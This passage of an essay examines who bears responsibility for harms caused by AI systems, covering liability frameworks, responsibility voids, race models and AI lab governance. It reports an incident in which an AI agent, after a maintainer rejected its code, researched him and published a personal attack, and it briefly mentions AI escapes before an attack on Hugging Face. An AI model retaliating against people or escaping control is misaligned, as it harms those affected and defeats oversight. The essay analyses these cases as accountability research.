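In a 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes a way to find the people responsible for a harm. He traces the harm back through five layers of human choice, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. At each layer he asks who made the decision and whether it caused foreseeable harm that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. He then asks how the law would divide responsibility. People are not liable merely for having a place in the chain, and the method does not assign percentages of fault.

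An incident from February 2026 is a good test of this argument because, at first, nobody seems responsible for it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the code library Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI assistants. The agent researched Shambaugh and published an attack on him on its blog, portraying a routine review as prejudice. The person behind the agent later told him anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight, according to Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. Many of the details in the table come from *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), which also studied the case.

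| Layer | What people choose | In the Matplotlib case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | The model's developer decided what counts as success in training. The operator apparently wanted the agent to get code accepted. |
| Training | Data, design and feedback | The developer's choices left a model that would write a personal attack on a named volunteer. |
| Deployment | Uses, permissions and safeguards | OpenClaw's default template encouraged a human-like persona, and agents could rewrite the file describing their own character. The operator's agent had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X. |
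| Instructions | What the user asks for | The operator says the agent acted on its own. |
| Continuing care | Monitoring and repair | The agent posted an apology, then went on submitting code to other projects. OpenClaw has no central switch to stop an agent. |

The operator bears the most responsibility, even if he or she did not foresee an attack on Shambaugh, because a barely supervised program that can publish text about real people is likely to publish something cruel or false eventually. OpenClaw's makers also chose defaults that made such an episode more likely. Their licence disclaims all liability, but that does not remove their moral responsibility. The model developer's share is harder to judge. Any model that can write sharp criticism can write an attack, so the developer's responsibility depends largely on what it tested and what it found.

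So there are people responsible in this case, but for more than a week nobody could identify the operator. An operator's anonymity is a serious obstacle to justice, but it is a different kind of obstacle from the one Matthias described.

Hilbert discusses four other obstacles. Several companies may have contributed to one harm, so he points to Superfund, the American law on hazardous waste, under which one party can be liable for the whole cleanup cost. The company may hold the evidence, so he would have courts presume a lack of care after a foreseeable harm unless the company shows otherwise. Without something like this presumption, the five layers would be hard to use in a real case, because a victim rarely has access to the training records. A system may have changed since its release, so Hilbert also examines later decisions. And lawsuits take years, so he wants governments to have more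 technical staff and to connect testing with enforcement.

Hilbert's method also assumes that people make the choices at every layer. That will become less true if developers hand more of training over to AI systems, although handing it over is also a human choice.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved what Matthias only argued. They model groups in which people and AI agents influence one another, and assign each member a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. They require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

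- **Attributability.** A member has a share only if its actions affect the chance of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound.** A member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given its own action and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a doctor might review an AI system's advice and send back updates that change its next advice. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each agent's autonomy between 0 and 1. The score is the product of how often the agent takes actions its supervisor would not approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

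Let *a* be the lowest score among the agents in such loops, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. Some outcomes depend only on the members of that loop, so under attributability only those members can have a share of responsibility. The proof shows that none of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, so their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires the shares to total 1, which is impossible if *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. For a loop of three, this threshold is about 0.667.

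A hypothetical trading firm, for example, has ten human staff, eight trading agents and a smallest loop of three. If the least autonomous agent scores 0.621, the shares can total up to 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is just above the 1 needed. If the score rises to 0.700, they can total only 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no audit or oversight board can fix this unless it also reduces the agents' autonomy. They also ran 3,000 randomly generated groups through the model, but they acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency. They have not measured autonomy in any real organisation.

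Those axioms are a poor fit for a real company. The foreseeability bound can leave some responsibility unassigned even without AI. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and fires. He knew that the chance of killing her was one in six, so the bound gives him at most a sixth of the responsibility if she dies. Nobody bears the other five sixths, so completeness fails. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result for groups below their limit only by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. Under the same bound, an AGI developer that knowingly took a 10% risk of catastrophe would bear at most a tenth of the responsibility.

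The attributability axiom leaves the developer out entirely in the cases that matter to the proof. Tibebu and Shemtaga define the crucial outcomes as those that nobody outside the loop can affect. To argue that such outcomes exist, they assume that an outsider's actions do not change how the members behave. This assumption may hold for a bystander, but not for a company that trained one of the members, because training largely determines how an agent behaves and executives decide how much autonomy to give it.

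Courts do not always divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1 either. When several defendants jointly cause an indivisible harm, a court may hold each of them liable for all of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite this rule as a model for highly autonomous systems, and they concede that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if a group can be responsible as a whole. A company is such a group, and the law has treated companies as single defendants for centuries.

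The theorem applies only to loops that contain a person, so it does not cover agents that run with no human involvement. Removing the last person from the loop would therefore put a system outside the theorem's scope, although most people would expect that to make accountability worse.

The paper makes more sense as advice to designers. It shows that if an organisation wants particular individuals to answer for outcomes in proportion to what they could foresee, it has to limit how independently its agents act. If the organisation understands this and still gives its agents more freedom, people can blame it for that choice.

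### Conditions in which nobody answers

Nguyen and colleagues ask when accountability is out of reach "regardless of effort". Their database search returned 472 publications, and they ended up analysing 15 papers. They then went back to 27 interviews they had recorded for a broader project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs such as AI engineering, seven were legal experts, and seven worked on the social side of AI. They had six years of experience on average. One team member coded all the transcripts, and the others discussed the results in regular meetings instead of coding the transcripts separately and measuring agreement.

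The study identifies 20 conditions in nine categories, which fall into three clusters:

- **Structural.** Too many people or companies share the work (*actor network dynamics*), the actor is one that nobody can punish (*sanction incapacity*), or the rules are unclear or unknown to those who should follow them (*regulatory gap*).
- **Technological.** Nobody can explain or trace what the system did (*systemic ambiguity*), it lacks the capacities that moral responsibility requires (*moral incapacity*), or it works too fast or changes too much for oversight to keep up (*temporal rationalization*).
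- **Normative.** People shift blame or defer to the machine (*accountability displacement*), describe AI as inevitable or beyond control (*ideological rationalization*), or put profit and speed first (*economic-driven prioritization*).

One of the engineers interviewed drew almost exactly the same contrast as Matthias, saying that in ordinary software it is clear that line 300 of some file caused the problem, but with AI it is not. The most useful finding is that practitioners often did not know about existing accountability standards, a problem that training can fix. This lack of awareness came up in 20 interview passages and in none of the 15 papers. Companies portraying AI as ungovernable came up much more often in the papers, with 27 passages against 4 in the interviews. These counts come from a small, hand-picked group and do not measure how common the problems are.

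Much of what Nguyen and colleagues call unaccountability can be fixed. Existing measures can deal with some of the conditions they describe, for instance by naming a person who answers for a system. Most would need new rules or incentives, which those who benefit from current arrangements will resist. Accountability is impossible in principle only if the party that is supposed to answer lacks the necessary capacities. Their example is an AI system, which cannot experience punishment or remorse. The study therefore supports the claim that machines cannot bear responsibility much better than the claim that nobody can.

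The same applies to the study's test of OpenClaw, which found 17 of the 20 conditions. At least three of these would apply to any AI system, however well people ran it, because they require only that the system is not a legal person, is not a natural person and cannot understand consequences. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the count. The Matplotlib case was unusual because the agent, posing as a human, was the only actor anyone could see. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

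A computer science professor in the study did not think it was hard to decide whom to hold responsible, saying, "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog."

### Legal personhood for AI systems

Some lawyers have suggested making it possible to sue the AI agent itself. A company has no mind, but it can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, because the law treats it as a person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for paying for the damage they cause. An agent with that status could hold its own money or insurance. If the agent in Shambaugh's case had had it, he could have sued the agent without first finding its operator, and no court would have had to decide whether the agent was conscious.

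The argument is most appealing when no person can be held liable. *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* (2021) notes that the people behind a system may be impossible to identify or beyond a court's reach. A court may also decide that nobody's conduct was closely enough connected to the harm, which would leave the victim without compensation.

Critics reply that the arrangement would mainly protect developers. A doctor and bioethicist writing in Truthdig calls it "responsibility laundering", because a company could say that the agent did it and the law would agree. The researchers who proposed the six-part test of autonomy similarly worry about blaming a machine that does not control its own conduct. A developer could set up a risky agent as a separate legal person with very little money, much as some businesses put their riskiest work into a thinly funded subsidiary. Victims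 could collect only what the agent had, and a fine would deter nobody unless a human being stood to lose by it.

Supporters could propose requiring every agent to carry enough insurance, but legislators can impose that requirement directly on developers and operators without creating a new kind of person. An operator who wants to stay anonymous is also unlikely to register or insure an agent, so personhood would be least useful in the cases that seem to need it most. It might still help with an agent that has outlived its owner, if somebody had set money aside in advance.

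Some American states are writing laws to prohibit AI personhood, according to Truthdig. In California, an analysis for the legislature warned that defendants might claim that an AI system's independence absolves them, and described the bill AB 316 as an attempt to eliminate that argument. The resulting law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by saying that the system acted autonomously, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains. A company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

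## Shared responsibility and the defence that others would build it anyway

A company that cannot blame its machine can still point to other people. It can point out that each engineer, manager and director contributed only a part of what happened, or argue that rivals would have built the same system with less care. Both arguments spread responsibility among so many people that nobody can seem responsible.

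### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to call any one of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or everybody. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each individual official helped to cause the outcome and could have acted otherwise.

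The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, updates her analysis for machine learning. The problem has four levels. First, no single person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a program and add code from elsewhere. Third, the finished program depends on other programs. Fourth, a fault may lie in the hardware rather than the software.

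Machine learning involves still more people. One group defines the task and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, others train it many times and keep the version that scores best, and another monitors it after release. When a firm builds on somebody else's trained model, everyone who worked on that model is involved too. If the maker never specified what the model was for, and the customer used it where it worked badly, each can blame the other with some justification. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. That seems right for a small model, which a researcher can retrain on different data to see what changes, but hardly anyone can afford to repeat a frontier training run for that purpose.

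Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that investigators often give up too early on finding who is responsible. He advises them to describe the outcome more specifically. It may be impossible to find one person responsible for all the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill, but easier to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. He also holds executives responsible for lapses they should have expected, such as skipped precautions in a company that rewards people for finishing quickly. After an AI disaster, an investigator following this advice would ask who shortened the tests, or who approved the release after seeing the results.

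Even then, the individual faults may look small beside the harm. Thompson's remedy is to put named people in charge of monitoring and correcting how the organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. These overseers need to be independent but also know the organisation well, and much of that knowledge comes from friends on the inside. Thompson admits it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by involving more people.

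He also criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission. An inquiry that depends on an AI company's cooperation would have a similar reason to avoid judging individuals.

### A launch that most directors oppose

Even when everyone's part is known, a group can make a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a company's three directors have agreed to launch a new model only if it is safe and its safeguards are adequate. They vote on the two questions separately.

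| | Is the model safe? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Own view on launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Launch |
| Director B | Yes | No | Do not launch |
| Director C | No | Yes | Do not launch |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Do not launch, 2 to 1 |

Both conditions pass, so the board launches under its own rule, although two of the three directors think it should not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

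Director A wanted the launch, but the philosopher Philip Pettit used a version of the case in which no member wants the outcome. The same would happen here if there were a third condition, that the model is secure against theft, and each director rejected a different condition. All three conditions would still pass by 2 to 1, and the company would launch a model that every director wanted to hold back. Pettit concluded that none of the members is responsible for such a result. Philosophers call this a responsibility void.

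If the board voted directly on the launch, it would refuse, but it could not explain why, because its recorded findings would be that the model was safe and its safeguards adequate. For most business decisions, a board might reasonably prefer the procedure that keeps its decisions consistent with its findings. But the direct vote seems better when a launch is dangerous and nobody can undo it, since a badly explained delay would do less harm than a mistaken launch.

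Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, said that Thompson and Pettit both reached their conclusions too quickly. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if she is capable of moral choice, her conduct helped to cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that made her less likely to help cause it. This test leaves no void in the board's case. Director B thought the model was safe, but she could have voted "no" on that question anyway, and the launch would have failed. Director C could have done the same on the question of safeguards. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees point out that Pettit's argument produces a void only if it is unreasonable to vote against one's honest belief, which he assumes.

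Pettit's assumption has some merit when the vote is about safety evidence, because a director who misreports her view of a test corrupts the record that others rely on. But she can also oppose the launch honestly by demanding a vote on it, having her opposition recorded in the minutes, or resigning. A director who did none of these would have a poor excuse, so true responsibility voids are probably rare in boardrooms.

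Braham and van Hees also prove a general limit. They consider three properties that a way of making decisions might have:

- **No dictator.** Nobody can force any outcome she likes whatever the others do.
- **No voids.** For every feature of the outcome, at least one person is responsible.
- **No fragmentation.** Everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

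If there are at least three possible outcomes, no procedure can guarantee all three properties. A hiring committee illustrates fragmentation. Its vote is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie until the chair votes for Ben. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, and Charlie does not. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. The chair is responsible for both.

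Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than a dictator or a void, though they concede that it makes blame harder to compare. Fragmentation still seems right in an AI company, because a researcher who rewarded reckless behaviour in training and an executive who released the model should answer for different actions. The theorem shows only that some combination of votes produces a void or fragmentation, not how often that happens.

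Responsibility voids are more common under a stricter test. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, hold a person responsible only if she could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Their example is American states where a death row prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have saved him alone, so on this test nobody is responsible for his death, even if the board and the governor decide in turn.

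A company would have the same flaw if its chief executive and head of safety both had to agree to stop a training run. If either could stop it alone, both would be responsible for letting it continue. That closes the gap in responsibility but creates what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion, in which each may leave it to the other to stop the run.

They also cite a theorem by Naumov and Tao about decisions that people make in several steps, with everyone knowing what has happened so far. According to the theorem, the only such procedures without responsibility gaps are "elected dictatorships", in which every possible course of the process reaches a point where one person can settle the matter either way. A company could adopt this arrangement by giving one named person the power to approve or refuse a launch at a fixed stage.

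One can check a board of three for gaps in responsibility by hand, but checking a large organisation is hard. For every combination of actions that ends badly, one has to look for a person who could have prevented the outcome whatever the people acting after her did. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is Π₃-complete, which in practice means that no known method solves it efficiently as the number of people grows.

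### The company as the responsible party

Another reply to responsibility voids is that the group itself is responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this view in *Group Agency* (2011). *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) defends it with the case of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

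List thinks that an organisation, like a person, can be responsible if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has reasonable access to the relevant information, and is free to choose. A frontier developer seems to meet these conditions, since it adopts principles, tests its models against them and can delay a launch. On this view, the company in the voting example is responsible for the launch even if every director opposed it.

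List warns against concluding that groups can fill responsibility voids just because such voids are undesirable. If an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians causes a stampede and nobody did anything wrong, there may be no one to blame, and the pedestrians are too loosely connected to count as an agent.

Thompson instead worries that blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. The members also suffer from any penalty, whoever was at fault. Responsibility therefore has to fall on the people in a company as well as on the company itself.

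The AI industry as a whole is more like List's pedestrians than like the ferry company. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek have no common board or procedure for making decisions together. Each can therefore claim that its own restraint would make little difference to what the industry builds.

### The arithmetic of replaceability

Sam Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

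Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes a similar case in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models (2026). It calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet". If powerful AI "is coming regardless", the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

To illustrate when the bet makes sense, suppose a company believes that its own system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a less careful rival's would carry 8%.

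| What the company assumes about the rival | Total risk if the company abstains | Total risk if it builds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% likely to build if the company abstains, gives up if it builds | 7.2% | 5% |
| 50% likely to build if the company abstains, gives up if it builds | 4% | 5% |
| Builds whatever the company does | 8% | 12.6% |

If a rival has a 90% chance of building AGI and its project would carry an 8% risk, abstaining carries a 7.2% risk. Building carries a 5% risk, so the comparison favours building. If the rival's chance of building is 50%, the risk from abstaining falls to 4%, which favours abstaining. The two options carry equal risk when the rival's chance of building is 62.5%.

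If the rival builds regardless, there are two dangerous systems. If the risks are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.95 × 0.92, or 87.4%, which leaves a 12.6% chance of catastrophe. If the systems tended to fail in the same circumstances, the total risk would be lower, but it could not fall below the 8% risk from the rival's system alone.

The claim that a rival's system is "coming regardless" can undermine the argument it is meant to support, because if it is true, building another system does not prevent the rival's. The company has to show that its own work either keeps the rival from building or makes the rival safer.

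Both are demanding. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to build if the company abstains. Building then reduces the total risk only if it cuts that chance below about 29%. If the rival is certain to build either way, the company has to lower the rival's risk from 8% to about 3.2% just to offset its own.

Defenders of Anthropic would probably rely on the second route. A developer at the frontier can study the most capable models, and its practices may spread. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published their own by the following May. This is decent evidence that Anthropic influenced other companies' written policies. Nobody has measured how much that influence reduced the risk, and a reduction of more than half is a lot to assume.

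There is also evidence that entering the race speeds up rivals. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Two months later, Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine and openly trying to provoke Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

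### The race model

In the table, the 5% and the 8% stay the same however many companies compete. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman did not make that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

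Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its choice alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), up to the maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%. With two teams and enmity of one half, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because a team can then win through skill and has less need to take risks.

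Knowing more about one's rivals can increase the risk. When two hostile teams can see each other's capability, the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows, or the other team will reduce its own safety and overtake it. The average lead is a third, so the average risk rises from 50% to 67%.

A careful newcomer therefore pushes the other teams to take less care by adding a competitor to the race, and it comes under the same pressure itself. An estimate of 5% that a company made before entering may no longer hold after a few years of competition.

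The result depends on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish ends the race and that every safety measure slows a team down. It also assumes that teams choose once, cannot drop out or make agreements, and know exactly how much risk each choice carries. Real companies have released one AI model after another at similar levels of ability without anybody winning outright. Some safety work also helps sell a product, because customers want systems that follow instructions. The race model fits best where accidents harm people who are not customers, since buyers then have little reason to pay for preventing them. Its percentages are not forecasts, but the effect of extra rivals and extra hostility seems plausible even where these assumptions do not hold.

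### Whether replaceability removes blame

Thompson argues that a company is not excused for building a system even if a rival would have built it otherwise. Someone who says "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" implies that the other person would then have been responsible. But that person could give the same excuse. If it works for anybody, it works for everybody, and no one is responsible for something that several people were willing to do. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause of an outcome if it would have been necessary for that outcome had no other sufficient action been present.

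In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) reach a related result without relaxing their strict test. Two factories beside a river each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg will kill the fish. If the factories decide at the same moment whether to dump it, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so neither is responsible if the fish die. Suppose instead that factory A decides first and B sees its choice. If A holds back and B pollutes, B is responsible. If A pollutes, nobody is responsible in the strict sense, because A could not have stopped B from polluting and B could not save the fish after A had polluted.

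But A is responsible for that gap, because if it had held back, anyone who polluted afterwards would clearly have been to blame. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that when *n* agents act once each, in a known order, someone is always responsible at some order up to *n*. AI developers act repeatedly, in parallel and partly in secret, so the proof does not apply directly to them. The reasoning still counts against a leading developer that goes ahead because others would follow.

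The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between excusing an act, which means admitting it was bad but denying full responsibility for it, and justifying an act, which means accepting responsibility but denying that it was bad. Replaceability fails as an excuse, but it could still work as a justification. A company that relies on it remains answerable for its own 5%, and has to accept the decision as its own and show that its system is safer and that building it improves on the alternative.

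Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would have to tell George to accept. He objected that this reasoning ignores the special responsibility each person has for what he himself does.

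Whether or not Williams is right, AI companies have a weaker case than George. George keeps the other man out by taking the only post in the laboratory, but a company that starts building AGI doesn't prevent others from building it too. An engineer deciding whether to join an AI company is closer to George's position, since the company will probably hire someone else if she declines.

The defence is also convenient for those who make it, since a company that estimates its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 8% stands to make a great deal of money if people believe it. If there is a 90% chance that the rival builds, the case for building fails once the company's true risk exceeds 7.2%, so a small error in its estimate would change the answer. Rivals can also make the same argument about each other. If two companies each believe they are the careful one but both carry an 8% risk, together they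 create a risk of about 15.4%. Altman presented OpenAI as a better alternative to Google, and six years later some of its staff left to build what they saw as a better alternative to OpenAI.

A self-serving argument may still be correct. It is fairer to judge people's sincerity by what they do when the rival is no longer a threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project to build the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would get one first. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up their attempt, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

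### A duty to seek an agreement

If a company is building a dangerous system only because others would, it should prefer that nobody build one. In the example with two determined builders, the risk is 12.6% if both go ahead and zero if both stop. A company that offers the defence honestly therefore has a strong reason to seek an agreement to stop, or at least to slow down. If it makes no serious effort to reach one, it probably has other reasons for building. Some of those could be good, such as developing new medicines, but then the company should defend them directly instead of pointing to its rivals.

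In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a random collection of people can sometimes be responsible for failing to organise itself. Frontier developers are far better placed to organise, because there are few of them, their leaders know one another, and they already negotiate contracts and lobby governments.

No company can make an agreement alone, so its duty is to try to reach one. Trying would include naming the conditions under which it would stop, offering to stop if particular rivals do, paying for ways to check that everyone complies, and supporting laws that would bind the company itself. OpenAI's charter promise to stand aside for a safety-conscious project is of this general kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry coordination in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, seven months after his company dropped its pledge to pause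 whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, whether or not it had a significant lead. Those positions are compatible, because a company can be willing to slow down with others but not alone. But they make Anthropic's good faith depend heavily on how hard it works for coordination.

Rivals that agree among themselves to hold back a product risk breaking competition law, so governments may have to authorise or arrange the deal. Developers in other countries may refuse to join, and a secret training run could be hard to detect. Biologists set a modest precedent for such a pause in 1974, when Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Biologists largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions in February 1975. That pause was short, and much less money was at stake than in AI.

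An imperfect agreement can still undercut the defence. In the invented example, the company had a case for going ahead when its rival was 90% likely to build. If an imperfect agreement lowered that chance to 60%, the risk from abstaining would be 4.8% and, by the same reasoning, the company should stop.

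## Who inside a company can stop the work

A developer that ought to stop needs someone with the power to stop it. The chief executive of any large AI company can normally cancel a training run or a release alone. It is less clear who could do so against the chief executive's wishes, and whether they would keep their positions afterward.

| Company | Who can stop a run or a release | To whom they answer | Who can remove them |
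|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the company's board, and (at least for releases) the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation | The company's board answers to the Foundation, which two state attorneys general supervise | The board can dismiss the chief executive, and the Foundation can replace the board |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the board | The stockholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elect the board between them | The board can dismiss the chief executive, and the Trust can remove directors it elected |
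| Google DeepMind | Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his superiors at Google | The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's management and board, though Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the shareholder votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg and the board | Meta's shareholders | The board can dismiss him, but he holds most of the votes that elect it |
| xAI | Elon Musk and the board of SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders | The board, but Musk holds most of the votes |

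### Three companies under their founders' control

At Google DeepMind, councils of senior staff review a model when it nears one of the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework. Members can ask hard questions, but they work for the executives whose product they review. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give an independent body control over AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

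Meta's 2025 framework commits the company to stop developing a model if it judges the risk critical and cannot reduce it. If Zuckerberg set that commitment aside, the directors could object, resign or dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Musk has similar power at xAI. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, but CNBC reported that it had given up this status by May 2024.

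A founder who cannot lose his job can also stop the work when an ordinary chief executive would be afraid of the shareholders, but this is an advantage only if he wants to stop. Bovens defines accountability as requiring a forum that can impose consequences, and a board can hardly impose them on a founder who controls its seats. The same problem would limit the board committees in the voluntary White House accord that Google, Meta and xAI signed in September 2026.

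### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no votes on it. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them.

More than 700 employees then threatened to quit and join Microsoft, and the company reinstated Altman within days, as The Hindu's *Microsoft executive Dee Templeton joins OpenAI board* reports. Many of the employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, and Microsoft gained a seat as a non-voting observer.

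The directors had the legal power to do what they did. They lost because the staff could take their knowledge elsewhere and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The board also gave the staff almost no reasons, which made it hard for anyone to take its side. The board had been poorly informed for some time. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

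The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concern about product safety. So it is uncertain how employees would respond if a board dismissed a chief executive over a specific danger and showed them the evidence. Still, any board that plans to rely on its legal powers has to consider how the staff and the largest investors will react.

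### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The board of such a company normally decides how to weigh the public's interests and what to report about them, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. OpenAI accepted stricter terms so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose the change.

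The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out those terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, and OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that it can do so at any time. The memorandum does not use the word "sole" for removal, which leaves open whether anyone else can remove a director. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not the stockholders' financial interests.

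The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has two powers:

- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- It has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the company and the Foundation.

Neither power explicitly covers training runs. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so the approval right probably extends to training. However, OpenAI has not published the contract or its interpretation of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners that opposed the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to release both.

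The committee has used its authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee's authority works in ordinary cases, although the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

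It is less clear that the committee is equipped for a serious dispute. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Nobody outside knows whether the committee heard about the May and June escapes before the attack on Hugging Face.

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve on the company's board. Most of the directors responsible for checking the company therefore also help govern it. Two who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are OpenAI customers.

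Delaware required that, within a year, at least two directors sit only on the Foundation's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kolter was one. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and advised the American government. He joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board without voting. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", though the safety committee's own work is mostly invisible from outside.

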